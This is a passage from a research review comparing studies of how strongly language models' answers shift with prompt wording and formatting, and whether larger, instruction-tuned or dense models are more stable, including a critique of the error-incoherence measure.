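| Qwen2 | 0.5B | 1.67 | 72B | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.68 | 72B | 1.27 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1.67 | 32B | 1.41 |
| OLMo 2 | 1B | 1.74 | 32B | 1.62 |

In Qwen2.5, the sensitivity score falls with each increase in model size. Other series are less regular. Qwen3 4B is slightly less sensitive than Qwen3 8B, and OLMo 2 improves from 1B to 7B, then stays level up to 32B. In the first generation of OLMo, the 7B model is more sensitive than the 1B base model, scoring 1.70 against 1.63. Size also predicts sensitivity poorly across families. For example, Qwen2 1.5B, at 1.48, is less sensitive than OLMo 2 32B.

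Instruction tuning lowered sensitivity in 14 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models, by 0.09 on average. The reduction for Qwen2 7B was 0.21, as large as the difference between the 7B and 70B base versions of Llama 2. The exception was OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, whose tuned version was slightly more sensitive. Qin and colleagues suggest that tuning trains a model to use each part of a prompt template according to its function, so that its answers depend more on the question.

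Adding solved examples also reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and for most models the first example had the largest effect. The tests used the two formats that had caused the most trouble without examples. Each example had the same format as the question that followed, so the examples could have made an unusual layout familiar as well as clarified the task.

Mixture-of-experts models were generally more sensitive than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. One possible reason is that they have fewer active parameters, so Qin and colleagues compared models with similar active sizes. The tuned Qwen3 30B-A3B, with 30B total and 3B active parameters, scored 1.58, against 1.48 for the dense Qwen3 4B. OLMoE, with 7B total and 1B active, scored 1.71, against 1.63 for OLMo 1B. The OLMo comparison is weaker, because OLMo 1B was also less sensitive than the dense OLMo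 7B. In the Mistral family, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B was less sensitive than that of Mistral 7B, but the tuned versions tied. The researchers attributed the base result to Mixtral's larger number of active parameters. In ToRR, by contrast, Mixtral was the less robust of the two.

To explain the mixture-of-experts result, they point to the component that sends each token to a few "expert" subnetworks, and propose that a small change of format could alter its choice. They did not test this directly. If they are right, two equally capable models could differ in stability because of their design.

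The main proposed mechanism concerns how many words a contribution involves. Contributions from up to a third of the words were the least sensitive to format, and those from more than two thirds were the most sensitive. Larger size, instruction tuning, dense design and solved examples all reduced sensitivity mainly by steadying the simple contributions, which involve few words, and barely affected the complex ones. This fits the idea that models first become stable on what is easy for them. It also suggests that a question whose answer depends on many words together could remain unstable even in a large model, although Qin and colleagues did not sort questions in that way.

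The score is limited as a measure of stability because large internal changes often leave the model's answer the same. In the example cases, 60 to 80% of the main contributions changed sign or changed by more than a factor of two even when the answer did not change. Qin and colleagues show that models with lower sensitivity scores tend to give more consistent answers, but a fall from 1.68 to 1.27 does not correspond to a known number of changed answers. The ranking of models hardly depends on the cut-off of 0.1, as the average rank correlation across 16 cut-offs was 0.99. The main patterns also held on open-ended tasks with paraphrased instructions, mostly in tests of Llama 2 models.

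### Clear prompts and confident answers

Accuracy and stability can also rise together for reasons other than mastery. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compares prompts instead of models, and reports from 132,000 systematic variants that prompts with better results also produce less variable output. The paper calls this a scaling law, but it does not involve model size. The steadier prompts used specific technical terms and stated explicitly what the model should do. A tool that rewrites prompts this way reduced the variance of performance on programming tasks by up to 40.7%. The model's abilities did not change, but clearer requests improved both its results and its consistency. The pattern may again be partly arithmetic, since scores near the maximum cannot vary much.

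Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account that does not refer to competence at all. They treat the model as a mathematical function and approximate the effect of a small change in the prompt by its gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to the input. If a rewording moves the model's internal representation of the prompt by δ, the log probability of the next token changes by at most about

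‖gradient‖ × ‖δ‖,

the size of the gradient multiplied by the size of the move. This bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Liu and Chu also find that the template around a question usually affects the scores of possible next tokens more than the question itself does.

The competence view can still hold even if knowing a subject well does not make a model less responsive to the template. The answer changes only if the shift in log probability is larger than the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose a rewording lowers the log probability of the right answer by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The model will change its answer if the lead was 0.5 and keep it if the lead was 5. If mastering a task mainly increases the lead, a competent model could be as responsive to wording as a weaker one and still give the same answer every time.

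## The view that size is a poor guide to stability

Larger models are usually more accurate, so if stability follows competence, they should usually be more stable too. Several studies have looked for this pattern and not found it. Some of them show only that large models are still sensitive to wording, which does not establish that size is irrelevant, because a 70B model could be sensitive to wording and still be more stable than a 7B one.

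### Early studies of formatting and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the prompt format, using rules that generate plausible layouts by changing separators, spacing, capital letters and option labels. They tested Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, two versions of Falcon 7B, and the closed GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy spread was 7.5 points, and on several tasks it was over 70 points. In a task about types of stereotype, removing two colons from the template raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 4% to 83%.

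Spreads were still large at 70B. Across 320 formats, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, and the spread was at least 29.2 points on a quarter of the tasks. This higher median doesn't mean that the 70B model is less stable than the smaller ones, because the 7.5-point median comes from only ten formats. Going from ten formats to 20 adds at least five points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. Sclar and colleagues also compared the 7B and 70B models directly and found large spreads at both sizes, though they used a compressed 4-bit version of the 70B model.

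Changing the format could change which model scored higher. When either the 13B or the 70B model led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, replaced accuracy with a measure based on the model's own probabilities. The model answers every wording of a question, and the researchers calculate how probable each answer would have been under the other wordings. For two wordings xᵢ and xⱼ, where yⱼ is the answer to xⱼ and Lⱼ is its length in tokens, the pair contributes

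|log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]| / Lⱼ.

The index is the average over all pairs and questions. If a one-token answer has a probability of 60% under its own wording and 30% under another, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A loss of confidence therefore raises the index even when the answer stays the same.

They concluded that more parameters do not necessarily lower the index, which also varied widely among eight models of 7B or 8B parameters. On MMLU questions with a mixture of spelling errors, new templates and paraphrases, it ranged from 0.44 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B to 1.41 for the instruct version of OLMo 7B. These values mean that the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 4.1 for OLMo. Instruction tuning roughly halved the index for Llama 2 but raised it for OLMo and Mistral, whereas Qin and colleagues later found a nearly uniform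 benefit with a different measure.

Another result from 2024 suggests that stability can even fall slightly with size. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites figures from Cao and colleagues for the chat versions of Llama 2. The standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7B to 0.156 at 70B, even though average performance improved. The 70B model scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and 45.48 points more with its best. The rise in standard deviation is small, and part of it may reflect the better average, since very low scores have little room to vary.

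### Ten models of up to 8B

The most detailed case against using size to predict stability comes from Karmakar and Chatterjee (May 2026). They tested ten instruction-tuned models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, which were SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), MNLI (identifying how two sentences are logically related), AG News (sorting news items into four topics), MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge (a subset of the ARC science questions). All models used greedy decoding and answered the same questions under each prompt, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

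The table gives the accuracy spread in percentage points. It covers four of the five prompts; the researchers left out the one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0B | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0B | 29.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7B | 39.8 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
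| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.1B | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 27.0 | 11.0 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0B | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 7.0B | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2B | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6B | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

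A clearly negative rank correlation between size and spread would indicate that larger models are more stable. Only AG News had a negative correlation (−0.244). The correlation was close to zero on ARC-Challenge (0.015) and positive on SST-2 (0.261), MMLU-Pro (0.304) and MNLI (0.474). None of the five correlations was statistically significant. In one comparison, on SST-2, Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8.4 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 12.0), while Mistral 7B, with nearly twice as many parameters, had a spread of 50.0 points (44.8 to 54.6).

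Those intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models. They show that these two models differ on SST-2 under these prompts, but they provide little evidence about size in general. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from size. The range of sizes is also narrow. The largest model has less than eight times as many parameters as the smallest, compared with more than 50 times in the Qwen3 family that Faghih and colleagues tested.

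Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences in training. Gemma 3 4B had a wider spread than Gemma 3 1B on all five benchmarks. Llama 3.2 3B had a wider spread than Llama 3.2 1B on three benchmarks and an equal one on two. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the 7B model had a narrower spread than the smaller model on MNLI, AG News and ARC-Challenge, but a wider one on SST-2 and MMLU-Pro. Across the three families, the larger model was less stable in ten of 15 comparisons and more stable in three.

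Low accuracy may explain some of the smaller models' good stability results. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%, the five models whose accuracy the paper reports scored only 16 to 29%. A weaker model could have a small spread simply because it was guessing and so stayed close to 10% under every prompt.

On ARC-Challenge, accuracy seems to be a better guide to stability than size. Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini averaged 90% and 84% accuracy and had spreads below five points. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 78% and 75% and had spreads of about ten points, while Gemma 3 4B averaged 71% and had a spread of 37 points. This fits the competence view, but five models are very few, and the comparison is partly circular because one bad prompt both widens the spread and lowers the average.

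The accuracy spread also does not show changes that cancel out, which can be common. In Sadrieh's own experiments with four models, an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, so a wording that helped on one question could hurt on another.

### Instability from the scoring method

Karmakar and Chatterjee left out the fifth prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought), because their scoring program can mark correct replies wrong. The program takes the first character of a reply as the answer if it is a valid option letter, and otherwise looks for a letter alone on a line. A reply that opens with "Looking" and gives the right letter within a sentence therefore counts as wrong.

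On ARC-Challenge, this cut the measured accuracy of the five main models from 71–90% to 10–20%, a relative fall of 72 to 88% that left all five below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then rescored the same replies in two ways. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of the reply and letting the model produce only A, B, C or D recovered 102.7%, so the models did slightly better with reasoning than with the other prompts.

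The first repair worked less well for Qwen2.5 7B, recovering 76.4% compared with 99.9% for the second. Some of the model's replies repeated a letter many times or reached the 256-token limit, and the search then picked the wrong letter.

Including this prompt with the original scoring would have changed the models' ranking. Qwen2.5 7B had the second-smallest spread of the ten on ARC-Challenge, at 4.8 points. Its spread would have risen to about 80 points, the largest among the five main models, mainly because its accuracy was the highest and so could fall the furthest.

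The same problem probably affects the most unstable model in the table, which DeepSeek made by training a 7B Qwen model on reasoning text from its much larger R1 model. The 7B model's spread on SST-2 was 91.6 points, so its accuracy under the worst prompt was at most 8.4%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. It seems much more likely that the program failed to read most of the model's answers than that the model systematically reversed positive and negative. The model's training encourages it to reason before it answers, and the four prompts allowed only 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so its reply would often have ended before it reached a conclusion.

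The repairs do not test this explanation, because Karmakar and Chatterjee applied them only to the five main models and the chain-of-thought prompt. They published the raw outputs, which would show how many replies contain a readable answer. Replies that stop too early would have to be generated again with a higher limit.

Without this model, the correlations between size and spread become 0.12 on SST-2, 0.38 on MNLI, −0.44 on AG News, −0.17 on ARC-Challenge and 0.21 on MMLU-Pro. All five move in favour of larger models, but their signs still differ and none is significant, so the conclusion that size predicts little in this sample does not depend on the outlier.

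Sclar and colleagues had already observed formatting failures. Their main scoring method compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, so it always produces an answer. When they instead required the reply to begin with the expected text, the median spread was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy under this stricter rule correlated with how often the model gave any permitted answer, at 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama 2 and above 0.93 for Falcon.

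How much these failures matter depends on the use. Software that expects a single letter will break if the model writes a sentence, so the instability is a real problem for the person who runs it. But the instability is weak evidence about whether the model would choose the same answer under each wording.

### Seven larger models on 19 problems

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, extended the argument to much larger models. They used 19 problems from physics, economics and six other subjects, each with a reference solution. Every problem appeared unchanged and in seven altered forms: paraphrased, with its facts reordered, expanded, shortened, set in an academic context, set in a business context, and with an added contrast to another scenario or a common misconception.

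The researchers scored each solution by its similarity to the reference solution, rather than marking it right or wrong. To do this, they used a small language model to turn each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared it with the reference solution's embedding. A case counted as stable if changing the problem moved the similarity score by less than 0.05. The table also gives the average size of the change in score and the similarity between the model's reasoning before and after the problem was changed. It corrects the paper's parameter counts for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.

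| Model | Total parameters (active, if fewer) | Stable cases | Average change in score | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30B (3B) | 79.6% | 0.049 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 235B (22B) | 69.7% | 0.072 | 0.891 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 70B | 50.7% | 0.086 | 0.832 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405B | 67.1% | 0.109 | 0.878 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B (3.6B) | 27.0% | 0.211 | 0.527 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B (5.1B) | 64.5% | 0.143 | 0.772 |
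| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B) | 67.1% | 0.107 | 0.783 |

de Zarzà and colleagues describe an inverse relationship between size and robustness within families. Only the Qwen3 pair clearly fits that description. The larger gpt-oss model is steadier than the smaller one on all three measures, although the text presents this pair as further support for the inversion. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found gpt-oss-120b to be the more stable of the two.

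Of the two Hermes models, which Nous Research built from Llama, the 405B version has more stable cases and more consistent reasoning. However, its average change is larger, so its unstable cases must involve bigger shifts. The paper's tests of the score changes showed no significant difference within any of the three families.

The errors in the paper's list of models also affect the comparison. It lists DeepSeek-R1 as a 70B model and both gpt-oss models as dense, but all three are mixture-of-experts models. With the correct figures, the rank correlation between size and the share of stable cases is about 0.34 for total parameters and −0.14 for active parameters. Seven models are too few for either correlation to mean much, but even the sign depends on which parameters are counted. The most and least stable models have almost the same number of active parameters.

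The similarity score is a questionable substitute for checking answers, because a solution with one wrong number can resemble the reference more closely than a correct solution written in another style. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically for reasoning, had an average score of 0.470, while Hermes 4 70B had 0.667. Style probably explains more of this gap than the number of problems each model solved. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may also have cut off models that reason at length.

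Each case had a single run at a temperature of 0.7, so the results mix prompt variation with seed variation. A model can look sensitive to the rewording when its solution would have changed anyway on a second run of the original problem.

Another difficulty is that the contrastive change does not reliably preserve the meaning of the problem. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the change as a stress test, but they include it in the overall figures. It lowered every model's average score, by amounts ranging from 0.088 for Qwen3 30B to 0.449 for gpt-oss-120b. For gpt-oss-120b, it accounts for at least two fifths of the average change in the table.

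The effect on the Qwen3 comparison could also be large. The published percentages correspond to 152 cases per model (19 problems in eight versions each). Qwen3 30B was stable in 121 cases and Qwen3 235B in 106, a gap of 15. Nineteen of the 152 cases are contrastive, which is enough in principle to produce the whole gap.

### Stability measured without accuracy

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) separate stability from accuracy most sharply, in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*. They argue that a model generalizes only if its behaviour stays the same when someone expresses a request differently, and they do not measure accuracy. They tested eight open-weight models and three closed ones on 16 prompts from each of six datasets, using free-form answers and deterministic decoding.

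The variations change politeness, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, length and sentence form. Some are more than superficial. The shortest version of "Who is the richest person in the world who didn't finish high school?" is "Richest high school dropout?" The rudest version tells the model "You're a joke", and a model could reasonably reply in a different tone.

For each prompt, the researchers calculate

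instability = √(average of Δ²),

where Δ is the change in some property of the model's behaviour, scaled so that it normally lies between −1 and 1. Two of the properties concern the answer itself: BLEU compares the exact words of two answers, and BERTScore compares their meaning. Others concern the model's internal activity, its confidence, and mirroring, which is the tendency to copy features of the prompt such as its length or tone.

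Omar and colleagues report that the 7B and 8B models are at least as unstable as their smaller counterparts on most of these measures. This is true of their published totals, but the larger models do better in all three pairs on BERTScore, the measure closest to whether the answer changes. The larger models' worse results come mostly from internal activity, confidence and mirroring. Mirroring includes giving a longer reply to a longer question, which many users would want.

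The paper describes its totals as averages that weight each prompt equally, but the totals for the three larger models do not match the results for the six datasets. Natural Questions, one of the six, seems to make up about three quarters of each total. The next table weights the six datasets equally.

| Pair | Instability in words (BLEU), smaller to larger | Instability in meaning (BERTScore), smaller to larger |
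|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 to 0.58 | 0.087 to 0.083 |
| Gemma 2B and 7B | 0.64 to 0.59 | 0.097 to 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 0.73 to 0.64 | 0.112 to 0.092 |

On this calculation, the larger model in every pair gives more stable answers on both measures. The differences are modest, particularly for the Llama models, which also come from slightly different releases. BERTScore has a similar weakness to the embeddings, because one wrong date in a long answer hardly lowers it.

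Differences between model designs are larger. Gemma 4 E4B, a newer small model, has an instability in meaning of 0.178, about twice that of Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3.5 9B has the lowest instability in meaning among the open-weight models, 0.080, but the highest instability in one of the confidence measures. These results support the claim that the different parts of stability need not improve together. They cannot show whether the more accurate model is also more stable, because that comparison requires accuracy scores.

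### What remains open above 8B

For models of up to 8B, there are enough counterexamples that nobody should choose the larger model simply on the assumption that it will be steadier. Karmakar and Chatterjee draw the same conclusion for the range they tested, and advise measuring the accuracy spread directly when users will phrase their prompts in different ways.

In these studies, models above 8B can be unstable, and stability does not consistently rise or fall with size. Llama 2 was still sensitive to formatting at 70B. The smaller of the two Qwen3 models was more stable than the larger, whereas the larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller. Nalbandyan and colleagues also consider size a poor guide to stability among models of up to 405B.

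A weak correlation across families could hide a benefit of size within each family. Suppose one family's accuracy spread falls from 10 points to 5 as its models grow, and another's falls from 40 to 20. The spread halves in both, but the smallest model in the first family is still more stable than the largest in the second. A study that pools models from many families would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Testing many sizes within one family isolates the effect of size more directly.

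## The view that the effect of size depends on difficulty

Hägele and colleagues tested many sizes of one model family, Qwen3, and sorted the questions by difficulty before looking for an effect of size. They found that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variation, falls with size on easy questions but not on the hardest. Much of the apparent conflict with the competence view arises because they measured this share rather than the amount of variation.

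The idea began with a blog post on AI risk by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the later paper. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, humans, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence, meaning how well one consistent set of goals explains their behaviour. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. The opinions of 11 people are weak evidence about whether a language model repeats its answers, which the later paper measures directly.

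### Repeated mistakes and varying answers

The bias-variance decomposition is a standard way to split a predictor's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer, and variance is how widely individual predictions scatter around their average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one trained model the same question repeatedly, changing the sampling seed and, in the multiple-choice tests, the solved examples in the prompt. In those tests, their variance therefore combines the effects of seed and prompt.

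The paper uses several versions of the decomposition. The easiest to follow is based on the Brier score and treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. Suppose the right answer is A, and a model chooses A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), and the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The variance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. The two add up to the error, 0.80.

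In this version, the variance is the chance that two independent runs give different answers, which is one minus the sum of squared answer probabilities introduced earlier. The error is 2(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer.

Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

In the example, error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. A model that always chose B would have a value of 0, since all its error would come from repeating the same mistake. A value of 1 means that all the error comes from variation.

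### Qwen3 and other models

The main experiment ran Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters at a temperature of 0.6. The models reasoned at length before answering. The questions came from GPQA and from MMLU, with 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten randomly chosen sets of solved examples. In a separate check with the closed model o3-mini, the overall estimates of bias and variance settled at around 30 samples, though estimates for individual questions did not necessarily settle by then.

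Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty, using the length of Qwen3 32B's reasoning as the measure, and divided them into equal groups. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, and the same questions tended to produce long reasoning at every model size.

Accuracy rose with size in every group. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in each, but variance fell quickly on easy questions and much more slowly on hard ones. In the hardest group, variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers call this last trend noisy. GPQA showed the same pattern.

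The researchers repeated the MMLU test with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence in the hardest group rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. On GPQA it tended to rise in the hardest group for all three families, but that comparison is less well controlled. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 copied the style of the solved examples, which contained no reasoning, so the researchers removed the examples for both. They also counted a reply with no readable answer as giving every option equal probability, which affected the results for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 but not Qwen3.

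In a separate experiment, the researchers trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Each model learned from many examples of a position and the correct next step, then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose.

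This experiment provides little evidence about stability in the sense used here. The models always chose the most probable token, so the scatter in their final positions must come from the 4,096 different starting points, not from sampling. Some of the smaller models' variance was also low because they got stuck partway and stopped moving.

### A larger share of a smaller error

A model can become more stable while its error-incoherence rises. The table gives an invented example.

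| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the Brier version, these errors correspond to accuracies of 75% for the small model and 95% for the large one. Two runs of the small model give different answers to 20% of the questions, compared with 6% for the large model, so the large model is much more stable in absolute terms. Its error-incoherence is still higher, because its bias is 87% lower than the small model's while its variance is only 70% lower.

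The competence view is about absolute variation. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count how many questions get the same answer every time, and by that measure the large model in the table would almost certainly do better. Under both views, a model should also give unstable answers to hard questions, since it has not mastered them. The Qwen3 results would contradict the competence view only if absolute variation rose with accuracy, but Hägele and colleagues write in their blog post about the paper that both bias and variance drop as models grow.

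The two views do conflict over what research to do next. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues see less need for separate work on stability. But if variance falls more slowly than bias on hard questions, it will make up more of the remaining error as models grow, and methods that reduce it will become relatively more useful.

One such method is ensembling, which combines several answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues tested it on GPQA with the closed model o4-mini, collecting 320 samples per question and averaging the probabilities from groups of up to 32. Averaging E samples cut variance to about 1/E of its original value and left bias unchanged. Averaging four runs would therefore cut the large model's error in the table from 0.10 to 0.055, and the small model's from 0.50 to 0.35. With very many runs, the errors would approach 0.04 and 0.30.

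Error-incoherence, at least in the Brier version, is therefore the fraction of the error that averaging over unlimited runs would remove. It is 60% for the large model and 40% for the small one. Averaging is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

Absolute variation can also rise with accuracy when accuracy starts low. A model that always makes the same mistake on a question becomes less stable when it starts to get the question right half the time. Lunardi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reworded benchmark questions. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51 among models of up to 15B parameters and 0.79 among models of 16B to 150B. Part of the negative correlation probably comes from weak models, such as BLOOM 560M, that seem to have ignored the question.

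### Objections to the measure

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a flaw in the main version of error-incoherence, which averages the logarithms of probabilities. A Qwen3 answer is a single letter, so the chosen option has a probability of 1 and the others 0. Zero has no finite logarithm, so Hägele and colleagues replace the zeros with 10⁻¹², whose logarithm is about −27.6. These values dominate the average. If a model chooses A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, the averaged answer gives A a probability of more than 99%.

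As a result, the bias almost disappears whenever the most common answer is right, and the calculation treats all the error as variance. Error-incoherence on that question is about 1, whether the model is right in 60% of runs or 99%. If c is the share of runs that give the most common answer and p is the share that give the right one, the value for a question is approximately

(1 − c)/(1 − p).

The next table applies this to an invented question on which a larger model is both more accurate and more stable.

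| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the right answer, A | 10% | 90% |
| Runs with the wrong answer B | 80% | 10% |
| Runs with the wrong answer C | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that two runs differ | 34% | 18% |
| Error-incoherence, logarithmic version | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Error-incoherence, Brier version | 0.19 | 0.90 |

Hägele and colleagues report that the different versions of the decomposition give qualitatively similar results. The last two rows show why this is limited reassurance, because the Brier version also rises steeply with accuracy. On a question with only one possible wrong answer, Brier error-incoherence is simply p. For a whole set of such questions with accuracy m, it is

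m × (1 − corrected agreement),

where corrected agreement is the measure defined earlier, which allows for the built-in link between accuracy and stability. If corrected agreement stays at 0.5, error-incoherence rises from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.475 at 95%.

The GSM8K figures from Faghih and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a real model family. Rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was correct less than half as often for Qwen3 32B as for Qwen3 0.6B, yet the formula gives an error-incoherence of about 0.41 for the 32B model and 0.27 for the 0.6B model.

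By the same arithmetic, higher accuracy tends to push error-incoherence up, so a flat trend on hard questions is compatible with larger models making errors that are more concentrated on particular questions. The fall on easy questions is stronger evidence of this concentration, because it runs against that tendency. As models get larger, the few errors left on easy questions are increasingly the same ones every time. Some of these may come from mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation assumes is correct. A model that always gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key would count as consistently wrong.

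*An Investigation of Model Coherence* also compares the original measure, error-incoherence, with four alternatives. Error-incoherence is higher for the largest model than for the smallest in both Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but all four alternatives are lower for the largest model in every family. On the question of whether larger models vary less, these results undermine the claim that size stops helping overall. They don't rule out an exception among the hardest questions, because they compare the smallest and largest models on all questions together.

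In an earlier critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to using a ratio at all. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of 0.999, though it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken model that always gave the same output would score as perfectly coherent. RobertM also disputes the paper's summary of its results. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence falls with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rises slightly in the hardest, and he thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

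Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the critique. In a comment below it, one of them agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. They still defend the ratio because they want to know what kind of errors models make, not how many. That is a reasonable aim for research on how AI systems fail, but a person choosing a model for stable answers needs the variance itself, because the ratio can rise even when the variance falls.

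### Reasoning length as a measure of difficulty

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning, both for Qwen3 and for the closed models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They consider this their most robust finding. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this link. To separate difficulty from reasoning length, the researchers split the 30 answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Answers that happened to have longer reasoning varied more, although accuracy was similar in the two halves. They found the same for longer sequences of actions on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for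 every model tested except Sonnet 4.

Another blog post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Longer answers would then vary more for any model, even if the extra reasoning did not make the model less stable. The median split cannot rule this out, because it compares short and long answers to the same question without controlling for which answers each length makes possible.

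Reasoning length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. People rated the difficulty of GPQA's questions, and the closed models' average reasoning length was similar across the three hardest levels. Reasoning could be long because a question needs many routine steps, or because the model keeps switching between two options.

That second possibility would bias the comparison between sizes, because Qwen3 32B, the largest model tested, also supplied the reasoning lengths that defined the groups. If it reasons longest when it is uncertain, the "hardest" group will contain the questions on which its answers vary most. The smaller models did not influence the selection in this way. Variance would therefore seem to fall more slowly with size than it really does in the hardest group, and more quickly in the easiest, which matches the reported pattern. Reasoning lengths are correlated between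 sizes, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Another analysis in the paper gives some reason to take this seriously. When Hägele and colleagues grouped GPQA questions by each model's own reasoning length, error-incoherence was nearly identical at all Qwen3 sizes. But the groups then contained different questions for each model, so this is not a clean test either. Sorting the questions with a model from outside the family would show how much of the rise in the hardest group comes from using Qwen3 32B to sort them.

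## Comparisons within the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families

In 2025, Nalbandyan and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, from 7B to 405B. Faghih and colleagues did the same in 2026 for six Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 32B. In both studies, larger models usually changed their answers less than smaller ones in the same family. Most of the exceptions were small models that repeated the same wrong answer or declined to answer.

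### Ten prompts, reordered options and five seeds

Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models, seven of which have a larger or smaller counterpart in the study. The other two are Llama-3 70B, from the generation before Llama-3.1, and Yi-1.5 34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

Each model went through three tests. The prompt test used ten instructions that differed in wording, the position of the question, and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The order test put the right answer in the same position for every question in a run, so it was always A in one run, always B in the next, and so on. The seed test ran one fixed prompt with five seeds at a temperature of 0.7.

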